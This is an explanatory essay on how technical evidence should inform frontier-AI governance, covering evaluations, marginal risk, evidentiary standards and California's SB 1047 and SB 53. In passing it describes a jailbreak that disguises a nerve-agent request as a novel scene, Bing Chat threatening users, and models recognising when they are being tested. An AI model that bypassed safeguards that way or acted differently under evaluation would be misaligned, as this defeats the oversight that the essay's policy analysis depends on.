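# Technical Evidence and Official Decisions in the Governance of Frontier AI

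## What would it mean for AI governance to rest on technical evidence?

AI governance is the set of laws, official decisions and company commitments that determine how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Some of those decisions now concern individual models. In June 2026, for example, a US government order took two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Such decisions raise the question of how closely officials should follow the findings of technical experts. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and aircraft have faced the same question for decades. People often answer that AI policy should be "evidence-based". Hardly anyone objects to the phrase, but people use it to make quite different demands.

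### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. A general-purpose model can write code, translate a letter and answer a chemistry question, whereas a spam filter does one job. The set of frontier models changes fast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from March 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and newer models have since overtaken all three. A law about "frontier models" therefore needs a way to update its scope.

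An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way around a safeguard, such as presenting a request for those instructions as a scene in a novel.

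Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already make possible. Researchers try to measure it with uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 25 of 100 complete it with a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. But if 24 of 100 complete it with a rival's model that is already on the market, the new model adds only one percentage point. Both figures are correct, so someone has to decide which comparison matters. Practice is still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, issued a draft on the subject in November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven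 Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI.

An evidentiary standard sets how strong evidence must be to justify a given action. American police need probable cause to search a house, while a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict a defendant. In 2025, several AI companies applied a fairly low standard when deciding whether to add safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they released new models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

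The standard of evidence can reasonably vary with the rule. Process regulation requires developers to test, document or disclose, and so it produces evidence. Substantive regulation limits what they may build, release or use. If the concern behind a rule proves unfounded, a duty to publish test results will usually have cost less than an order to withdraw a product. Some rules also set the standard in advance. Under an if-then rule, a developer must take a specified precaution if a model is found to have a specified dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks typically take this form.

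### Who produces the evidence

Technical evidence consists of findings about what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work, obtained by methods that others can examine. In an expert assessment, people with relevant technical knowledge judge those findings, including how uncertain the findings are. The people who provide the evidence and the assessments differ greatly in what they get to see.

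Developers have the most evidence about a frontier model, because they hold the model, its training records and the logs of how customers use it. They also choose what to publish. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

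Government institutes see what developers agree to show them. The American institute, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can observe the underlying abilities, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. Anthropic and OpenAI, partners since 2024, continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).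 These agreements are all voluntary. The institute doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it has assessed several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. It has also run joint tests with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, generally work by arrangement with a developer or a government, and the arrangement determines how much time they get and how deeply they can investigate. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani says that evaluators' results should be reported with those conditions.

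Academics mostly have the same access as ordinary customers, though they can also examine the internals of open-weight models. Security researchers look for ways to bypass safeguards in products already on sale. Developers' terms of service often forbid this, so a researcher who finds a bypass risks being banned or sued. Bommasani and colleagues favour legal safe harbours for outside evaluators.

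### Assessing a risk and managing it

Even a perfect evaluation would give a regulator only part of the answer. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book, is the classic statement of this point. By the early 1980s, US agencies that regulated chemicals had been through bitter public fights over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and critics proposed moving the scientific work out of the agencies. Congress asked for a study, and a committee of scientists, lawyers and policy specialists wrote the report.

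The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the facts to establish what harm a hazard does to those exposed to it. Risk management compares the available policies and picks one, combining the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. A decade later D. Warner North, who had sat on the committee, wrote in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that this distinction was perhaps the most widely reproduced part of the book. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it has built principles from the book into its own practice.

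The committee divided assessment into four steps. Analysts ask whether a substance causes a given harm (hazard identification), how the probability of harm changes with the dose (dose-response assessment), how much of the substance people encounter (exposure assessment), and how large the resulting risk is, with what uncertainty (risk characterization). Most of these steps have a rough counterpart in AI, though the dose-response curve has no obvious equivalent. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network resembles hazard identification, and determining who can use the model, with which safeguards switched on, resembles exposure assessment.

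The committee itself explained that assessment and management are not cleanly separated, because analysts must choose how to proceed when data are missing. In one of its examples, scientists wanted to know what dose of the carcinogen dimethylnitrosamine would give cancer to one rat in a million. That is far too rare to observe in a laboratory, so they extrapolated with three mathematical models, which gave doses of 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. An agency that adopted the lowest figure would arrive at a dose ninety times smaller than one that adopted the highest. The choice of method for converting doses from animals to humans could also change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35.

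Where science does not favour one option, analysts may choose according to how cautious they want to be. The National Research Council committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". A scientist may sincerely see the choice as professional judgement, while an official sees it as a decision about how strictly to regulate. The committee recognised that assessors may be tempted to use cautious assumptions for substances their agency already wants to regulate and lenient ones for the rest. Even so, it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because this would add no knowledge and would make assessors less responsive to regulators' needs. It preferred written guidelines that state the choices in advance.

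AI evaluators face the same kind of choice when they decide how many attempts a model gets, whether the human participants are novices or trained chemists, and how much uplift counts as "meaningful". The choice of what to test matters too. Under the remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute is to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Harms that are harder to demonstrate therefore get lower priority before any test has begun. CAISSI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the office that assesses the risks has an interest in how other countries manage them. That is a good reason to want its assumptions in writing, though it doesn't make its findings wrong.

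### What people mean by "evidence-based"

Some people think officials should not act until the evidence reaches a certain standard. Casper and colleagues collect several statements of this view. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024, he wrote that the approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of the mass-casualty harms the bill addressed. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for keeping existing rules until the marginal risks of AI are understood. Seventeen researchers took a milder position, asking for a high evidentiary standard only where policy is "highly committal", meaning costly or hard to reverse.

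A condition can also work in the other direction. Drug regulators demand evidence of safety before a company may sell a medicine, so the seller loses when evidence is missing. Anyone who makes evidence a condition therefore also has to say what happens until the evidence is available, and they can't use that evidence to decide.

A less demanding view is that officials should weigh evidence along with costs, benefits and the size of the possible harm. They may then act on thin evidence when the possible harm is very large, or leave a well-documented harm alone when every remedy is worse. Bommasani and colleagues lean this way. They count modelling, simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred, because they consider the science of AI too immature for a narrower standard. Standards also differ between other fields. Bommasani told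 Stanford HAI that health policy may look to randomised trials while economic policy may accept forecasts. The weakness of this view is that officials can comply with it too easily, since a minister who skims the test results and then does what he had already planned can still claim to have weighed them.

Others mainly want reasons that other people can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" in place of verifiable evidence. The same demand applies naturally to governments. Officials would have to state what they relied on, how they obtained it and how it led to the decision. They could still act on a suspicion, as long as they disclosed it and its grounds and let critics challenge both. In practice, disclosure has limits. A full account of a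 working jailbreak, for example, would help others use it, so people with clearance have to do some of the checking among themselves.

The 2025 biological-weapons tests show how far apart these positions are, even though someone holding any of them could fairly call it evidence-based. Suppose a government had wanted to block the models because nobody could rule out the danger. Someone who requires demonstrated harm would have opposed the block. Someone who treats evidence as an input could have supported or opposed it, depending on how they weighed a small chance of an epidemic against the benefits of the models. Someone who cares about checkable reasons would have asked to see the tests first.

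### How decisions and expert assessments diverge

An official decision is an act of a government or regulator that permits, restricts or requires something, or a choice not to act. Divergence is a gap between such a decision and what the available expert assessment supports. Experts disagree about how likely the severe harms from AI are, and a decision within the range of their disagreement does not diverge from their assessment. Rejecting a policy that experts prefer is not by itself divergence either, because assessing a risk is different from deciding how to manage it. For example, an evaluator who reports that a model gives novices a large uplift is assessing a risk, but an evaluator who adds that the government should therefore ban the model is making a judgment about how to manage it.

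Sometimes officials dispute the facts. For example, experts might report that a model gives novices little help in making a chemical weapon, while a minister believes it gives them a lot. Better tests might show which of them is wrong.

In other cases officials accept the facts and weigh the stakes differently. The minister agrees that the help is slight but thinks any help with a chemical weapon is too much, or agrees that it is substantial but thinks the model's value to medicine outweighs it. Further testing will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about risk management, and elected officials have at least some claim to settle it.

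Officials may also never consult the experts, or never disclose what they learned. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a decision reflects a mistake about chemistry, an unusual view of the stakes, or sound judgment based on evidence they haven't seen. The last is a real possibility when testing is classified, so silence is only weak evidence that a decision was groundless. But it prevents outsiders from showing that the decision was well grounded.

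Any of these can lead to too much restriction or too little. A government may pull a model that experts consider no more dangerous than its competitors, or leave a model they consider hazardous on sale. Too much restriction is easier to notice, because an order has a date and an author, and the company it affects has a motive to complain. When officials do too little, there is often no document to examine, and the problem may be discovered only after something has gone wrong.

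## Why should governments need technical evidence before they restrict AI?

People have different reasons for wanting officials to hold technical evidence before they restrict AI. An investor may fear that officials will block a useful product because of a rumour, while a civil libertarian may worry more about a ministry that can shut down a company without giving reasons. Much of the published argument for requiring evidence comes from American computer scientists and one venture capital firm, and much of it grew out of the fight over SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

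### What evidence is supposed to prevent

Governments misjudge new technologies, and good evidence lets them correct some of these mistakes before they become rules. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, recalls that many people called OpenAI's language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Companies later offered far more powerful models for years, with what he considers minimal effects on the threat landscape. People also predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado saw no meaningful example of this.

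Encryption is a stronger example, which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages, so it restricted exports, proposed back doors for its own use and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later executive decisions undid these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on the technology. But nobody can work out from a list of false alarms how often alarms are false. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the early internet, when teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and acknowledge that government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the damage.

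Another argument is that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the seventeen academics who asked for a high evidentiary standard (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) found no solid evidence for the thresholds in two existing rules. President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act both used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which developers owed extra duties. The American threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold of 10^25.

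Whether a restriction is proportionate also depends on where in the chain of events a government intervenes. If tests show that a model gives novices real help in designing a pathogen, officials could order the developer to withdraw it. But an attacker would still have to obtain materials and equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to pick up from text. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would also stop attackers who never used AI. To choose between the two remedies, officials need to know how well each works and what it costs, and they can't learn either from an evaluation of the model.

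Sometimes acting early is expected to cost less than failing to act. In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a study of climate economics for the British government. It estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year, while failing to cut them would cost 5% or more. These figures were projections, so policymakers could use them before the losses occurred.

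Evidence also gives people something to contest. A company that receives an unexplained order can complain but has nothing to rebut. If officials say that a model completed a certain attack in eight of ten attempts, the developer can rerun the test or show that a rival's model succeeds in nine. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ask whether outsiders can verify the quantity on which a rule depends. Outsiders can often reproduce evaluation results, but they may have no way to observe the size of a training dataset. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and few complied.

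Courts need this evidence too. Under a constitutional doctrine, American judges weigh the burden that a state law places on out-of-state commerce against the law's benefits. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that judges almost never have the data to do this well. Both write for Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in the startups that they say such laws would burden. The lack of data is also a problem for opponents of these laws, since a judge without it can't confirm that the burden is excessive.

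The argument from legitimacy applies whether or not a restriction turns out well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They report that many scholars opposed SB 1047 for this reason. The bill's supporters gave justifications that persuaded people who already expected catastrophe from AI but made it seem to everyone else that the government was exceeding its authority.

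Public opinion in California was divided enough to make the principle relevant. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 residents cited in the California report, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. But someone who thinks a new model could start an epidemic can also reasonably reject the belief that it is safe, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that people can decline to smoke but can't opt out of AI's effects on society. If every policy rests on a belief that somebody may reasonably reject, the principle favours inaction only if one already thinks that restricting people is worse than leaving them exposed. Many liberals do think so, but that is a moral position, which testing cannot establish.

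Good evidence gives a government reasons it can defend in public, but people may take decades to accept them. In 1984, sixteen years after the US government required seat belts in new cars, a *Washington Post* poll found that 65% of Americans opposed laws making people wear them. The federal safety agency estimates that seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

The last argument is about power. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these features an intervention has, the more justification they demand. They cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of official control. They also expect such powers to grow,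 because a government that restricts one model must then deal with open-weight models of similar ability, and then perhaps with the researchers who know how to build them. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

Requiring officials to show evidence makes it harder for them to use safety as a pretext. A government that wanted to punish a company for its politics would have to explain why it had left a rival's equally capable model on the market. This protection depends on how much of the evidence critics can see, because an official who may keep the findings secret can use the pretext almost as easily as before.

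### From a high standard to a duty to find out

In 2024, seventeen academics defended a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, warning that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Because they also considered current understanding "quite limited", their standard left little room for strict rules in the near future. They cited SB 1047 as an example of a debate in which researchers had no agreed evidence to work from.

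They proposed actively gathering evidence through studies of marginal risk, more openness from developers and early-warning systems. They also asked for a "blueprint" that would map conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that the blueprint closely resembled the if-then commitments that safety researchers had been promoting for a year. With such commitments, people can agree on how to respond to a capability even if they disagree about whether it will ever appear.

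All seventeen signed a longer article in the journal *Science* in July 2025, joined by Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who had just helped to lead California's working group on frontier AI. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of both texts, said that policy could speed up the production of evidence, so that governments would not be "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The article omits the earlier demand for a high standard of evidence before highly committal policy. Instead, the twenty scholars write that policymakers should not remain idle and acknowledge that interested parties have used calls for evidence to delay regulation.

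The scholars ask how evidence should inform policy, what state the evidence is in, and how policy can produce more of it.

They compare the different norms for using evidence in health and economic policy, and they don't pick either as the model for AI. They ask for evidence that is credible and that officials can act on. To find it, they recommend assessing marginal risk, because comparing AI with existing technology shows which dangers are new and where a government could usefully step in. They also point to an existing United States law, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which President Trump signed in 2019. It requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence and to appoint an officer to evaluate their programmes.

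The scholars find that methods for judging evidence about AI are immature. Medicine has formal systems for grading the quality of studies and combining them, but AI has little comparable beyond the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio leads. That report found clear evidence of present harm from scams, sexual imagery made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations. In early 2025, the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control was partial, and experts' predictions differed widely. The scholars treat this disagreement as a reason for governments to commission research.

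The scholars recommend that governments encourage developers to test models before release and to bring in outside testers. Those testers should say publicly whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results. The scholars also recommend requiring major companies to disclose their safety practices and test results to governments and the public. They cite a 2024 index that scored fourteen companies on transparency. According to the California report, the companies averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

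Testing before release can't show how people will use a model afterwards, so the scholars also want governments to monitor harms. Nobody has yet settled what counts as a reportable event, who must report it and who should be told. The scholars want a legal safe harbour for outside researchers who follow rules of conduct and disclose flaws responsibly.

Two recommendations concern more than the models themselves. One is to fund and regulate areas where evidence already shows a weakness. Computer security is inadequate with or without AI, so improving it would help even if the fears about AI proved exaggerated. The other is for governments to help experts reach a consensus, including about what remains uncertain, through processes open to all sides and free from pressure.

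Most of these proposals are process regulation, for which the 2024 text never demanded a high standard of evidence, so the 2025 article changes the emphasis more than the principles. The 2024 text listed questions about disclosure that needed further study, and the 2025 article calls on governments to require disclosure. But the later article doesn't explain how much evidence would justify a restriction. The 2024 text gave a rule for this, though a vague one, since it never defined a "high" standard. The 2025 article mentions if-then protocols as a promising direction and leaves the relationship between evidence and action to future work, so a minister who accepted every recommendation would know much more about a dangerous model but still not know when to ban it.

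### The more sceptical versions

Casado would keep the existing rules for now because they took decades to develop and already apply to every AI product. Governments adapted when the internet brought a new kind of threat, such as worms that spread from machine to machine. But their attempts to regulate mathematics and to put back doors into phones failed and may have weakened security.

His test is harder to pass than it first appears because he defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change in policy, rather than any added risk. A model that made familiar cyberattacks ten times cheaper would add a great deal of marginal risk in the ordinary sense, but arguably none in his. He also doesn't say who should do the research or what finding would be enough, so there is no set point at which the existing rules would end.

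The factual part of Casado's case has held up less well than the rest. In December 2024 he could write that discussion of marginal risk was still about hypotheticals. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues could cite OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and a test in which its o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Casado could answer that these findings were about ability, came mostly from the companies themselves, and had not been followed by an attack. But he had asked for an understanding of the risk, and had not required that an attack happen first.

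In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated*, published in January 2026, Casado and his firm again ask for rules that target harmful uses of AI rather than its development. They add that uncertainty about regulation already discourages companies from releasing open-source models and drives American developers towards Chinese ones. On a panel that Fortune (2024) reported, Casado said that he had been driving the conversation on SB 1047 and should not have been, since an investor like him was plainly biased. Dawn Song, one of the seventeen academics, sat beside him and spoke of a "madness" about AI regulation. She had counted some 120 federal proposals in a year and 600 more in the states. Casado's interest in the outcome is a reason to check his examples, though it doesn't refute his argument.

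Narayanan and Kapoor are also suspicious of restrictions, but for different reasons. They doubt that the evidence officials want will become available in time, or that it will settle much when it does. They mainly criticize the practice of assigning a probability to catastrophe and using it in a cost-benefit calculation. If an outcome has a value of U and a 10% chance of occurring, the analyst counts it as 0.1 × U, adds up the figures for each policy and picks the policy with the highest total. An insurer can do this because it has records of millions of car accidents, and a poker player can because the rules of the game fix the odds. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither such records nor fixed rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of the policies are just as uncertain, since a restriction might even raise the risk it is meant to lower.

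Narayanan and Kapoor separate two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurement showed which. A 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade is different, because there is no fixed fact yet for more observation to reveal. They place a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, in the first group. They call such a risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In their view, this supports funding the research and counts against restricting people's freedom in the meantime.

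In the meantime, they recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes funding hospitals and power companies to find flaws in their own systems, reporting accidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, because the knowledge is already widespread and because a defence with a single barrier fails completely when someone gets past it. Resilience has its own evidence problem, which they discuss only lightly. Nobody knows how much resilience would be enough against a model that finds software flaws faster than a hospital can repair them.

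This view is in some tension with the other camp's, and Narayanan belongs to both camps. In April 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that experts were unlikely to reach a consensus on the risks of AI because their disagreement comes from different worldviews. Three months later, he was among the twenty scholars who urged governments to help form a consensus. The scholars did warn that this would be difficult, and experts may find it easier to agree on what is uncertain than on what will happen.

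Since then the two men have softened their position on some measures. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats voluntary testing before release as one of the less extraordinary interventions and grants that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. It also accepts that limits on access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They still think such limits would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow the leading closed ones so closely. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organisation to study how society adapts to AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to get early warning of its effects. Their programme still centres on resilience, but it now plans for faster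 progress in AI.

### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, gave both sides a specific bill to argue over. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire independent auditors. The state attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. The bill left the content of the safety plans largely to the companies, so Transformer described it as making developers adopt if-then commitments without dictating what those commitments were.

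California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, divided leading AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research, but Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was in favour, while Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li were against. Supporters thought that severe harm might come within a few years and that the bill required little more than the companies had already promised. Li argued that it would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models, and would hurt open-source and academic research. Both sides had read the same published evaluations. They disagreed about how the technology would develop and who would bear the burden of the rules, and no test available in 2024 could have settled either question.

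Newsom vetoed the bill mostly because of its scope. He wrote that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities. He also agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

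Within months the first of these objections looked well founded. Bommasani and colleagues point out that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that a relatively small developer could produce a highly capable model at lower cost. But the objection applied only to how the bill selected models, and gave no reason to think that the models it did cover were safe.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li, Chayes and Cuéllar to prepare advice for the state. Li had opposed the bill and signed the 2024 text, so the bill's supporters had some reason to be wary. But the group sought comments from supporters, including Bengio, and received more than 60 responses to the draft it published in March 2025. The final report, published in June, took no position on any particular bill. To defend its broad view of evidence, the group wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to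 predict that it would cause extensive harm.

The group focused on measures that would let people outside the companies see more of what the companies were doing. Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and expanded it in July along lines the group had suggested. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The group's advice and the law compare as follows.

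| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publication of safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Publication of pre-release test results, with the testing conditions | Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part outside evaluators played |
| Incident reports, narrow in scope at first, compulsory for developers and open to users | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and members of the public may do so |
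| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors and conduct that breaks no law | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks, including when they report a serious danger that breaks no law |
| Independent assessment of risks, with a safe harbour for outside researchers | Requires no independent audit and creates no safe harbour |
| Disclosure of where training data came from and how people use the models | Adds nothing on either, though a separate 2024 law covers training data |
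| Thresholds that fit the purpose of the rule, with caution about company size and about training compute used alone | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

The working group summed up its approach as "trust but verify", but SB 53 left gaps where that approach would have required companies to let others check their work. Under the law, a developer describes its own tests and safeguards, and the public learns whether outsiders took part but can't require them to. Illinois has since gone further by making audits compulsory.

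SB 53's thresholds are also odd, because they combine company size with compute. The working group advised against sorting developers by general measures of company size, and it thought compute suitable at most as a first filter. A small company with a dangerous model therefore escapes the heaviest duties. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047. But SB 53 requires a state agency to review the definitions every year, so the legislature can correct them.

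The evidence changed between the veto and the signature, not only the politics. The findings on biology were part of this change. Anthropic also added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out the need for them, and Google reported that one of its models had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Researchers also found that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. All of these findings strengthened the case for regulation.

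The politics changed as well. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, so the states had less reason to leave AI regulation to the federal government. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53.

But the largest change was in the bill. It no longer contained the general duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement or the compulsory audits, though it still required developers to write a safety plan and follow it. If new evidence of danger had been the main reason Newsom changed his mind, he would probably have signed a law at least as strict as the one he had rejected. He signed a milder one, which suggests that the lighter requirements mattered more.

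The 2024 academics' view supports a more favorable reading of Newsom's decisions. On that view, moderate evidence can justify disclosure requirements because they impose little burden, but a broad duty of care enforced through lawsuits needs stronger evidence. Newsom would then have applied one standard to two different bills and been right both times. The record fits this account as well as it fits the political one. We could distinguish the two only by knowing what he would have done with SB 1047 in September 2025, but the bill did not reach him again.

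## Can a demand for evidence leave a serious risk unaddressed?

Evidence takes time to gather, and AI models keep changing while people gather it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". If officials act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and if a model's abilities jump suddenly, officials may be too late to prevent the harm.

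In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. Researchers can't yet reliably predict how a model will behave, and developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. Even good evidence might not lead to timely action. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a major law typically takes years to pass while the best models improve from month to month. The 2026 edition also notes that acting early can entrench a bad rule.

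The early internet is an example of waiting too long. Bommasani and colleagues write in the California report on frontier AI that researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s, when the network served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines online. It spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but did not reform the network's underlying design, and by the time the internet became commercial, it was too late to make that design secure.

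*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but argues that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm would be severe. It defers some other risks until more is known about the relevant capabilities. On this view, a demand for evidence is most dangerous when the harm would be severe and no evidence would appear until the harm occurred.

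### Why the missing evidence may be the bad news

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence reaching officials is systematically biased, often in favour of AI, so collecting more of it won't correct the bias.

Part of the bias comes from what companies disclose. Before 2020, AI developers published most of their code and methods, but they have since become more selective. They also have a legal reason not to record dangers. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help a plaintiff persuade a jury. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent case at Meta. Four employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather certain sensitive data. Meta replied that it would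 have deleted material only to protect minors' privacy.

Disclosure about AI models has also declined by one measure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers changed their criteria in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

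Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way still described different groups with subtly different language. A government that counted only the hostile statements would conclude that developers had solved the problem.

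A harm that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made warnings easier to neglect. But they were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine flights in a row about 39% of the time.

AI researchers are mostly English-speaking men who have tended to benefit from new technology, and their backgrounds affect what they look for. Western researchers who test a model for fairness often concentrate on race and gender, and may miss caste discrimination in India. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a review of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned that the technology might do harm.

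Estimates of industry funding for AI research vary widely. Hiscott reports a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding from one. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, read the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading conferences and found that industry had funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. The figures are compatible because the 88% includes any tie over a whole career, while the 10% includes only funding declared in a paper, and neither figure is evidence that the research was wrong.

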